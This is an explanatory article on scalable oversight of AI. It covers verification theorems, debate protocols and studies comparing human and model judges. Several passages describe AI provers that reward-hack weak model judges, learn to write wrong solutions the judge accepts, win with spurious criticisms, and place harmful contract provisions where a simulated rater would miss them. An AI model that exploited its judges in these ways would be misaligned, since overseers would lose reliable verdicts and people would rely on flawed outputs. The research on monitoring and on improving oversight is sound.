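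The odd-or-even problem takes exponentially many queries, more than any model could make on a long input. Developers mainly need to check tasks that a model can carry out but that would take raters too long to repeat. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) extended the impossibility to these tasks (ROM stands for "random oracle model"). For any number of steps t, there are t-step computations with a random oracle that no verifier can check through a single prover while making substantially fewer than t queries. This holds even with many rounds of interaction, and even if cheating provers are assumed to have limited computing power.

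Suppose the result depends on every one of 10,000 random answers and the verifier makes 100 queries. The cheating prover picks one answer, pretends it is the opposite, and otherwise follows the honest prover's instructions. The verifier has about a 1 per cent chance of querying that answer, so the cheating prover succeeds almost as often as an honest one would. Cheating this way also takes no more computation than being honest, so limiting the prover's computing power does not prevent it.

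Barbara and colleagues have a second theorem for computations in which the prover also supplies a witness, such as the plan for the literature review. In general, the prover's messages then cannot be much shorter than the computation, even if the verifier makes many queries.

### Checking a random sample

These impossibility proofs use computations that one wrong answer can overturn. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, excludes such computations by requiring ε-robustness, which means that the output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a literature review relies on 10,000 judgements and ε is 1 per cent, no set of up to 100 wrong judgements could change its conclusion.

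The simplest protocol for robust computations then has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every query with its answer, and sends a hash of the list. A hash is a short fingerprint, and a prover with limited computing power cannot find a second list with the same one.
2. The prover uses a standard cryptographic protocol to show that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation ends in "yes" if the answers on the list are right. No human judgement is needed here, because the answers are taken as given.
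3. The verifier picks entries at random, the prover reveals them, and raters answer the same queries. The verifier rejects if any answer differs.

If at least 1 per cent of the answers are false, one random check misses them with probability at most 0.99. The chance that 300 independent checks all miss them is at most

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The published protocol makes 2/ε checks, which is 200 here, and about 13 per cent of the time all of them miss. About 1,375 checks would reduce that chance to one in a million. These numbers do not depend on the length of the computation, so 300 checks work as well for ten million judgements as for 10,000, but they would save nothing in the original review, which covers only 300 studies.

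The prover must commit to the list of answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) remove the interaction, so that a prover can write a short proof and update it as a conversation with a user continues. The verifier holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check. They also prove that, in general, a fixed public check with few oracle queries and short public parameters cannot replace the secret key, even when the computation only takes the majority of the answers.

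As in debate, the prover gets its answers by predicting what raters would say, and the theorem assumes that these predictions are right. An honest prover that is wrong about 1 per cent of raters' judgements would fail at least one of 300 checks 95 per cent of the time, even though a robust conclusion would survive its mistakes. A verifier could solve this by allowing a few errors. With 1,000 checks and up to four errors allowed, a prover with 0.1 per cent false answers passes more than 99 per cent of the time, and one with 1 per cent false answers passes about 3 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that a query always has the same answer. If raters disagree, each check needs enough of them to show what most raters think.

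### How many tasks are robust?

*How to Avoid Debate* defends this restriction much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend theirs, by pointing out that human answers contain errors anyway. It also suggests making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. We don't yet know which realistic tasks are robust enough.

Asking several readers about each clause does not help with the contract in which all 500 clauses must pass. With m readers per clause, there are 500m answers, and a prover can hide one bad clause by misreporting about m/2 of them, which is one answer in 1,000 however large m is. Catching the lie 95 per cent of the time would take about 3,000 checks, while asking one reader about each clause takes only 500. A large review that averages its results is a much better candidate, because a false answer about one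 study barely affects the average.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same hash, so a hash offers no protection against it. For such provers, *How to Avoid Debate* gives a protocol that uses no cryptography. This protocol has to check both that each listed question is the one the plan would ask and that the answer is right.

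If all the questions are known in advance, the prover can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that it copied them correctly, because no human judgement is involved. But suppose the plan is to ask readers first whether each study has a flaw, and then whether each flaw is serious. The second-round questions depend on the readers' first-round answers, so proving that those questions are the right ones involves the oracle again.

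The verifier can use a weaker tool, an interactive proof of proximity, to establish that a list is close to one with the required property while reading only a few of its entries. Here, it would establish that the first-round answers are close to some list that leads to the prover's second-round questions. There may be many such lists, because the step that produces the questions need not be robust even if the whole plan is. A cheating prover could wait to see which entries the verifier wants, then choose the nearby list that suits it best.

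To prevent this, the prover starts by sending a checksum, which is a short summary of each round's list. Suppose a round has 10,000 entries and "close" means differing in at most 100 of them. Two lists close to the same list can then differ from each other in at most 200 places. The checksum comes from an error-correcting code, which gives different checksums to any two lists that differ in between one and 200 places. At most one nearby list can therefore match the checksum, so the prover can't choose between nearby lists later. The checksum has about 200 symbols, compared with the list's 10,000 entries.

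### What the protocols cost

*How to Avoid Debate* gives the resource requirements of four protocols. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of human judgements in the computation, D is the length of the computation's longest chain of steps, and d is the number of rounds of questions that depend on one another. Õ(...) is like O(...) but also ignores logarithmic factors and, here, the length of a query.

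| Setting | Secure against | Rater queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | Any prover | O(σ/ε) | Õ(σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(D) |
| Robust, questions may depend on answers | Any prover | Õ(σd/ε) | Õ(σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) | Õ(dD) |
| Robust, questions may depend on answers | Provers with limited computing power | O(1/ε) | Õ(1/ε + n) | O(1) |
| Low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Õ(n) | Õ(1) |

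In the first two protocols, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ. In the third, the published bound is one half, which the verifier can reduce by repeating the protocol.

Security against any prover requires a lot of computing from the verifier, because the term εℓD grows with the number of judgements, ℓ. With a million judgements and ε = 1 per cent, εℓ is 10,000 and 1/ε is 100. The verifier may treat a computation as less robust than it is by using a smaller ε, and at 0.1 per cent both figures become 1,000. This cuts the verifier's computing by up to a factor of ten but requires ten times as many ratings, so it is a poor choice if people are the scarce resource.

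### Oracles with a formula behind them

The last row of the table assumes, instead of robustness, that a polynomial of fairly low degree gives the oracle's answers. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes its queries and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u).

One query is enough because two different polynomials agree at few points. For a computation with a million queries and an oracle of degree 1,000, a false F can match the right answers at no more than a billion points. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the verifier's chance of picking one of these is at most about 3 in 10³⁰.

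This setting also restores Shamir's theorem. *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) recounts Aaronson and Wigderson's result that one prover can again settle PSPACE problems involving an oracle if the verifier can query a low-degree encoding of it.

The protocol with the fewest queries is of no use with human raters, because it queries the oracle at G(u), a random point of the field that almost never encodes a real question. A database can answer such a query because there is a standard way to extend its entries to a low-degree polynomial.

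### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, avoid the impossibility result by having the oracle sign its answers. In one of their examples, an AI system assesses from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a physician answers the medical questions. The physician digitally signs each answer with a signature that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. The AI system can then prove its conclusion to an employer who never consults the physician. The computation does not have to be robust, so the method would work even for the 500-clause contract.

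However, nobody can sign a predicted answer, so the physician has to answer every question in the computation, which is the work that prediction was supposed to save. Signatures are therefore more useful when experts have already answered and many other people need to rely on their answers.

Chiesa and colleagues focus mainly on privacy. They prove that, without signatures, a prover cannot in general convince a verifier while keeping the underlying data secret, and that debate does not solve this. Roughly, the verifier has to show someone a medical record to check a judgement about it.

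### One prover or two

*How to Avoid Debate* describes the need for one truthful prover as an especially worrying requirement of debate. This objection is stronger than the one about equal computing ability, because a developer has to rely on training to produce a truthful prover, whereas the theorems on debate do not require equal computing ability.

Proponents of debate can reply that using a single prover also requires a restrictive assumption. The table compares the two approaches in the case where every reader would give the same answer and the provers know this.

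| | One prover | Two competing provers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings needed if one false answer can change the result | In general, about as many as there are judgements | One |
| Ratings needed if changing the result takes more than 1 per cent false answers | About 300, for a 5 per cent risk of missing them | One |
| What exposes a false answer | A random check | An honest opponent |
| Predictions that every copy of the model gets wrong | A random check can find them | Neither prover disputes them |

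The last row shows an advantage for the single prover, because random checks do not depend on what any model believes. A developer could also add them to a debate. For a robust plan, a few hundred random checks would protect against widespread false predictions even if B were useless, but someone would still have to check the ordinary steps.

Debate also works better when nobody has told the prover how to do the task. *How to Avoid Debate* assumes that the verifier knows the computation but lacks the resources to run it, and leaves open what to do when the verifier has no description of it. In debate, A can write a plan and B can attack it. Goldwasser and Kalai's protocol for robust computations partly closes this gap by letting the prover supply a witness, provided that the computation needs little memory.

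### If a model stands in for the reader

One can infer from these theorems that neither the random-oracle results nor the need for robustness applies if the verifier replaces human raters with a model that simulates them. A person is a black box to the verifier, but the model's developer has all of its weights and can write out the calculation that produces each answer as a circuit, so the computation no longer contains an oracle.

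Classical single-prover methods work again if a neural network simulates the human. Cryptographers can already prove that a neural network produced a given output, and Chiesa and colleagues cite such proofs for systems from image classifiers to large language models. A prover could therefore convince a verifier that a simulated reader answered all 10,000 questions in a review as claimed, without an opponent or human rater. This would work even for a plan that a single wrong answer would overturn.

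However, the proof would certify only the simulator's output. If the simulator labels study 57 flawed but real readers would judge it sound, a proof that the simulator labelled it flawed is still valid. Whether the simulator agrees with people is again a question about an oracle, so the earlier limits apply. If 300 randomly chosen answers all match those of real readers, the verifier can be about 95 per cent confident that the simulator disagrees with them on fewer than 1 per cent of such questions. That may be enough for a robust review, but not for a contract that depends on every clause.

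## Experiments comparing human and model judges

Several recent experiments have shown the same or similar debates to both people and models. They measure accuracy, the share of a judge's verdicts that are correct, and fidelity, the share that match the verdicts of the people the judge stands for. If people judge 70 per cent of yes-or-no claims correctly, a judge that is always right has 100 per cent accuracy but only 70 per cent fidelity.

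A model judge needs to be accurate when a debate is about whether a proof is valid, but has to match the human raters when the question is one of human judgement, such as whether a clause is ambiguous.

These experiments do not directly test the protocols from the theorems. The judge usually reads a whole debate and picks a side, whereas a rater in the theory answers one small question about a disputed step. Most of the questions also have factual answers, because researchers need known answers to measure accuracy.

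### More accurate than people, but not much like them

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. In each of 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against one of 121 claims, citing sources, and a participant could question them over three rounds. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent before the debates to 70.1 per cent after them. Another 448 sessions used consultancy, in which a single prover argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. Accuracy in those sessions fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

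GPT-4o then judged the same claims. In one version it had no further instructions, and in another the prompt gave it the persona of a participant, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate | Agreement with the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1% | |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 78.5% | 66.1% |
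| A judge that is always right | 100% | 70.1% |

The personas raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points, to 78.5 per cent, but agreement with people fell slightly. (The provers knew the judge's persona in these debates. When they did not, accuracy was 77.3 per cent.) Rahman and colleagues see the accuracy as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced models. They may be right, but accuracy does not make the judges good simulations of the participants.

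Two judges who are often right will often agree, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. For the persona judges and the people, the expected agreement from this alone is

0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 ≈ 0.61.

The actual figure of 66 per cent was only five points higher. For the judge without a persona, the same calculation gives 58 per cent, and the actual figure was ten points higher. The last row of the table also follows from arithmetic, since a judge that is always right agrees with people exactly when they are right. Knowing whether each claim was true would therefore have predicted the participants' verdicts better than imitating the participants did.

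Personas helped more in consultancy, where they raised agreement between GPT-4o and human judges from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent. Without personas, agreement was barely above chance, so GPT-4o and people responded quite differently to a one-sided argument.

Agreement with one person is a hard test, though. If 70 per cent of readers would call a claim true, even a model that predicts that share exactly can match a randomly chosen reader at most 70 per cent of the time. Prover A has to give this share in the stochastic protocol, and these agreement rates do not measure how well GPT-4o could estimate it.

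### Why people began below chance

A larger study led from the University of Buenos Aires found less favourable results for model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested 507 people and collected more than 75,000 decisions from models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 scientific and technological subjects. Each prover made three speeches of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier one.

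In the study's main result, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Guessing between two statements would give 50 per cent, so the starting figure looks oddly low.

It comes from one of the study's five groups, the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again without further discussion. Carro and colleagues had written each false statement to fit a false general belief. For example, they asked about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. People who believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will prefer the false statement, since there would have been no flights to ban.

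The researchers also kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. In this group, nine of the 45 people who held the false belief about their topic (20 per cent) chose the right statement, as did 29 of the 47 who held the true belief (62 per cent). Overall, 38 of the 92 people (41.3 per cent) chose correctly. People who know nothing about a subject score about 50 per cent, but people with a false belief about it can do much worse.

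This group also seems to have started with lower accuracy than usual. In the other four groups, people with false general beliefs were right 30 to 38 per cent of the time, and each group as a whole began at 50 to 52 per cent. Some of the 16-point improvement may therefore be a return to a more typical score.

Combining the three groups whose members read a debate and then answered the same question again before talking to anyone gives a more reliable estimate. Of these 324 people, 157 (48 per cent) were right before the debate and 190 (59 per cent) were right afterwards. After reading the debate, 58 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way. If switches in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. So debate probably helped people, but by about ten percentage points rather than 16.

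Consultancy did not improve the judges' scores. The 80 people who questioned a single prover scored 51 per cent before and 49 per cent after, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Their final score was nine percentage points lower than that of the 92 people in the debate group, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A false belief in a person and in a prompt

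The model judges could already identify most of the right statements before the debate. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 85 per cent of the time. To make the comparison with people fairer, Carro and colleagues prompted the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table gives accuracy before and after debate for the group of 92 people and for three of the models.

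| Judge | With the true general belief | With the false general belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% | 41% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 50% → 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4 ended only seven points below the people overall, but the middle columns show that it responded to debate very differently. Debate corrected many of the people who began with a false belief, whereas it moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards the belief in their prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved in the same direction as people, but four fifths of its verdicts were still wrong when its prompt contained the false belief.

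The models also applied their general beliefs too consistently. Before the debate, people chose the statement that fitted their general belief 67 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the models. A person may doubt that supersonic aircraft exist and still vaguely remember hearing about Concorde. A model told to doubt it usually applies that doubt to the specific question as well, and so exaggerates how much the belief would affect a person's answer.

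The prompts may partly explain this, because they told the models to answer authentically from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat these instructions as conflicting, in which case the results partly reflect how it resolves the conflict.

The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference from the COVID-19 study. Sceptical participants in that study began with an accuracy of 62 per cent and mainstream ones with 64 per cent, so a person's general outlook hardly affected whether they got a claim right. A sceptical persona could therefore leave most of GPT-4o's knowledge untouched. In the Buenos Aires study, the false belief directly implied the false statement, so a model that followed its prompt had to give the wrong answer. Whether a persona helps or harms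 a judge's accuracy may thus depend on how closely the belief bears on the question, and a developer would need to check the persona's effect for each kind of question.

### Several raters and several copies

The stochastic protocol relies on asking many human raters, and a developer might hope to replace them with many calls to a model. Carro and colleagues tested small panels of human judges and small panels of model judges.

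The 216 individual human verdicts were sorted into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43 per cent of groups before the debate and 63 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to the more confident members raised the final figure to 65 per cent. A separate group of 127 people discussed the debate in small chat rooms. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63 per cent before the discussion to 62 per cent after it, but they became more confident.

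People's confidence was a useful signal of accuracy when they gave it straight after the debate. Across the debate and discussion groups, about 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of 85 or higher, which made up a little over a quarter of the total. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence was harder to interpret because it fell after every kind of session, including those that made the model more accurate.

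Adding more copies of the same model to a panel made little difference. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4, again with beliefs assigned in their prompts, reached 54 per cent by majority vote with three judges and 56 per cent with seven, a gap that chance could easily explain. Copies of one model are not independent raters, so the extra votes mostly duplicate the existing ones.

Discussion between copies of the same model could make their judgements worse. In panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 17 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 9 per cent of the time. In mixed panels, which used five models with varied demographic personas, the figures were 11 and 28 per cent, so discussion favoured correct answers. It raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. Because the experiment varied the models and personas together, it cannot show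 which helped.

When three judges running the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. These results agree with the earlier finding that discussion among models often strengthens shared mistakes. They also suggest that developers who must use model judges should draw them from several model families and count their votes separately.

### Realistic questions, little resistance

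A simulation can look convincing in ordinary use but fail when someone tries to exploit it. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues report on an example from law. At US Supreme Court hearings, the justices interrupt the lawyers' arguments with questions. Lawyers practise with colleagues playing the justices, and the lawyer Neal Katyal has described using an AI system to prepare for a 2025 case on tariffs.

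The researchers, most of them at Princeton, gave language models the facts of a case, the legal question and the transcript of the argument up to a certain point, and asked them to predict what a particular justice would say next. Human evaluators, including law students, found the simulated questions very realistic and often rated them as highly as the real ones. The simulated questions touched on more than 60 per cent of the broad legal issues that the real justices raised.

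The models did less well at the level of fine detail, where even the best covered at most 41 per cent of the issues the justices raised. They also almost never asked hypothetical questions, which real justices often use to find out how far a lawyer's argument extends. An evaluator who reads one simulated question at a time can easily miss such a gap, because each question may be realistic even if the full set is unlike what a justice would ask.

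The largest gap appeared when Zhang and colleagues changed the lawyers' behaviour. Even the best simulators objected less than 40 per cent of the time when a lawyer deliberately broke the rules of courtroom conduct, and they noticed less than 10 per cent of the time when the lawyer made inflammatory political remarks or began arguing for the other side. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user, which training on human preferences tends to encourage.

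No real justices heard the altered arguments, so the tests measure the models' resistance but don't compare it with human resistance to the same passages. But justices readily challenge inconsistent arguments, and it is hard to imagine one ignoring a lawyer who has changed sides. A high score for fidelity on ordinary transcripts would not have revealed the problem. This matters for debate because training rewards the provers for finding whatever unusual arguments a judge fails to challenge.

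### When debate helps a model judge

In 2024 the main question was whether debate could help a weak judge at all. Khan and colleagues had models debate reading-comprehension questions about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped both human and model judges, and the human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. But part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the text, which the judges needed to answer the questions.

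*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models in place of human judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see the same material as the provers, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. All the judges were models, so the results do not show whether people would have responded the same way.

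The newer studies give the judge the full question and compare its answers before and after the debate, or with and without a second prover. The models are also much stronger, which creates a new difficulty, since a judge that already knows the answer has little to gain. In the Buenos Aires study, the models without assigned beliefs began at 72 per cent or higher in the cases the paper singles out, and debate had no consistent effect on them:

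| Judge without an assigned belief | Before debate | After debate | Clear evidence of a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

All but the last of these judges finished with accuracy well above the 58 per cent that people reached, so a developer interested only in accuracy would prefer most of the models to people. But the models' advantage came from knowledge they already had, and debate is meant for questions where the judge lacks that knowledge. Reading arguments from a much stronger model cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, by a third. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best for model judges when the gap between judge and provers is neither too small nor too large. They call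 this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly, and because people benefited despite presumably facing the widest gap.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a more precise condition. In their version, a strong model solves a problem and a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether the solution is right. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives its own verdict. They compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution without a critic. This kind of consultancy is fairer than the older one because the model never has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

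*When does debate help a weak judge*, a post the same researchers updated in June 2026, gives results for eight combinations of models and tasks in code, mathematics and logic. Adding the critic improved the judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in five of them and made no clear difference in the other three. The gain came mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. Without a critic, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted every solution that Claude Opus 4.6 defended, so its accuracy was 61 per cent, the share of solutions that were correct.

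Two conditions separated the successes from the failures in the original experiments: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. Where debate failed, the judges tended to summarise what the critic said and treat it as evidence without checking it. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because the experiments covered only five combinations.

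Even in some of the successful cases, the judge seems to have relied heavily on the critic. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, recall (roughly, the share of cases the judge identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The cases the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the drop. Still, the researchers conclude that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's answer without checking it. In the theorems, the verifier's own check protects true claims, but a judge that simply accepts the critic's answer provides no such protection.

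The critic in these experiments was also free to agree with the solution, so it had no reason to be dishonest. A commenter on the post objected that this setup was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Their results therefore show that an honest second opinion can help a weak model judge, but the experiments did not test what happens when both provers have learned to win.

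### Training against a model judge

A judge may be fairly accurate at first and become less so as the provers learn its weaknesses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a related effect in 2022. They chose a model as the "gold" judge, because it could give far more ratings than people could, and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. When they optimised a language model's answers to score well with one of the imitations, the imitation's scores kept rising, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and later fell. Because the experiment tested imitations of a model, it is only indirect evidence about imitations of people.

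In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate slows this kind of decline. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the rewards. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge never saw, so they could measure how well its verdicts matched them.

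In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution, and training rewarded the model for convincing the judge. The rewards rose, but after an early peak the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, a second player, B, criticised each solution before the judge decided, and B's reward was higher when the judge favoured the solution less. The same model wrote both the solutions and the criticisms. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable and the solutions stayed accurate for much longer.

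At its peak, accuracy on new problems was slightly higher with debate (74.7 per cent) than without it (72.6 per cent). A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how long the accuracy lasted. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop training.

The benefit depended on limiting how much B could write. In early runs with no limit, B's criticisms grew longer, and B won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them in some way. An even weaker judge failed sooner, but letting A reply to B's criticism compensated for this.

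The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the average vote determined the reward. As with the panels of identical judges, averaging does little to correct a shared bias, since a model that prefers long criticisms will probably prefer them in all eight votes.

Other results from 2026 point to the same danger. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics problems also made the solutions more accurate, but B learned to win with spurious criticisms. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examines models that train on their own verdicts without reference answers. This only works if the verdicts track correctness, and Zhou argues that they don't, for structural reasons.

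These three studies compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers, not with people's verdicts. They show that training can make a model judge less accurate, but they do not measure how quickly its verdicts would diverge from those of human raters. That divergence could happen sooner or later than the loss of accuracy, depending on whether people share the weaknesses that the provers exploit. For example, a long criticism may impress many people as well as the judge, in which case the judge would be wrong about the solution but still predict the raters' verdicts correctly.

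A 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, cited by Kenton and colleagues, shows that training on human feedback can also encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed.

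## Reasons for keeping real raters, and what a safety argument needs from them

Training on human feedback already uses models in place of people. A developer collects a limited number of ratings, trains a reward model to approximate them, and uses that model to score most of the outputs. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the verifier's oracle to be flawed in practice. A simulator, a model judge trained to answer as raters would, can replace the raters in their protocols without invalidating any of the proofs, but the verdict then reflects the simulator's judgement instead of the raters'.

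### Putting a simulator into the theorem

The theorems on doubly-efficient debate hold for any oracle. Let H be an oracle that answers as real raters do, and let S be one that answers as the simulator does. If every party uses S instead of H, the honest side still wins and the running times stay the same, but the debate settles whether the plan ends in "yes" when the simulator makes the judgements, rather than when people do.

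Suppose readers would find study 57 sound, but the simulator labels it flawed. In the deterministic protocol, if prover A correctly predicts the readers, it writes "sound". B names that entry, the verifier queries the simulator, and A loses. After enough losses like this, A will write "flawed". Both provers therefore learn to predict the simulator, including its mistakes, and their knowledge of people helps them only where the simulator matches people's judgements.

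Under the K-Lipschitz condition, if the simulator's probability of answering "yes" is within e of the share of raters who do on every query, replacing the raters changes the plan's chance of ending in "yes" by less than Ke. With K = 2 and e = 5 percentage points, a plan that ends in "yes" at least 67 per cent of the time with real raters still does so more than 56 per cent of the time with the simulator. However, e is the largest error on any query, and tests of simulators usually measure average agreement. A simulator could match people to within a percentage point on average and still be off by 40 points on one unusual type of question.

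A simulator also removes the protocol's largest burden, which is collecting ratings. With K = 1, the verifier needed about 20 million of them because it could estimate the raters' share only by sampling. A simulator can output its probability directly, so the verifier needs one call and can compare the two numbers exactly.

In the extreme case, the simulator is the same model that the provers use to predict people, so an honest A's prediction always matches the verifier's answer. The debate can still expose a prover that misreports its predictions or gets an ordinary step wrong, but nothing in training would reveal that an honestly reported prediction about people was wrong.

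### The argument for real raters

The case for asking people has four premises:

- On some questions, human judgement determines which answer is correct.
- A judge should not make the same mistakes as the provers.
- Training rewards provers for finding the judge's mistakes.
- Only new ratings can reveal that a simulator no longer matches people.

The first reason is strongest for questions like whether a contract clause is ambiguous. If competent readers disagree about what the clause means, it is ambiguous, and a model that labels it clear is wrong however good the supporting argument is. A simulator's answer to such a question is always an estimate of how people would respond.

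Factual questions are different because a rater's answer is only evidence about the truth. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes the aim of using language models to answer factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, with human supervision as a source of trust. A simulator's answers would be better evidence than a rater's if the simulator were right more often and the developer could tell that it was.

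Even where people set the standard, they apply it inconsistently, and a simulator might estimate their collective opinion more accurately than a few raters can. Suppose 75 per cent of all readers would call study 57 flawed. The share among three randomly chosen raters typically differs from this by about 25 percentage points. If a simulator's estimate is typically off by 10 points, a developer would need about 19 raters to match its accuracy.

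But the two kinds of error behave differently over a long training run. The raters' errors come from sampling, so they favour A in some debates and B in others and largely cancel out. A simulator that is 10 points too harsh on small studies makes the same error every time, and the provers will learn to exploit it. The developer also needs people to discover that error. So this premise requires human answers to compare the simulator against, but not necessarily a rater for every verdict.

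### Mistakes that the judge shares with the provers

Two provers trained from the same model may make the same false predictions about people, and then neither has a reason to object. If one challenges such a prediction anyway, a real rater can correct it, but a simulator built from the same model may not.

For example, suppose both provers are wrong about 100 types of query. Well-informed raters could correct all 100, given enough challenges. If the simulator repeats 80 of the mistakes, challenges can correct at most 20, and for the other 80 the prover that repeats the mistake wins. A developer who saw the provers and the judge agree on those 80 types might take the agreement as a sign that all three were right.

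One objection is that people are not independent of models either. Models learn many popular misconceptions from human writing, and a rater who asks a chatbot for help may pass on its mistakes. A simulator can also contain information that the provers lack, if the developer trains it on ratings the provers have never seen. A judge's value as a check therefore depends on where its answers come from. A model from a different family, trained on separate human data, would be a better check than another copy of the prover, while raters who copy answers from a chatbot would be a poor one.

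Another objection is that future models may be better judges than people. Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, discussed a version of this idea with 80,000 Hours. He thinks AI companies' plans rely partly on models supervising themselves as they become stronger. A developer that already had a perfectly well-behaved superintelligent model, he said, could probably use it to supervise the training of all its predecessors. But training has to happen in the opposite order, with weaker models guiding stronger ones, and nobody knows whether this works.

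### One wrong answer in a thousand

A simulator that gets 1 query in 1,000 wrong would be far more accurate than any model judge in the debate experiments, but it would still be wrong on about ten of the human judgements in a transcript that contains 10,000.

Ten errors hardly matter to a plan that averages all its judgements, but a single error can change the result if the plan approves a legal code only when readers accept every one of its 10,000 clauses. If the code has one bad clause, the simulator turns a rejection into an approval only by wrongly accepting that clause. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000 if its ten errors fall at random.

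A dishonest prover that writes the code itself, however, can put a harmful provision wherever the simulator would overlook it, and it needs only one of the ten or so such places. It could also try different wordings in one place. If each wording independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the simulator, trying 1,000 wordings succeeds 63 per cent of the time, and trying 5,000 succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, lists the ability to produce many candidate responses and select the most persuasive one as a reason why AI systems may persuade better than people.

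Training reinforces whatever wins, so over many debates a type of clause that the simulator overlooks will become more common in the drafts, even if the prover never deliberately searches for one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment on over-optimisation suggests that this can happen even when the judge begins as a good imitation.

The simulator's errors also hurt honest provers. If A predicts real readers' judgements, its answers will differ from the simulator's on ten of the 10,000 entries, and B can win by naming any of them. Unless A learns to predict the simulator instead, it will lose almost every debate against a B that can predict the simulator well.

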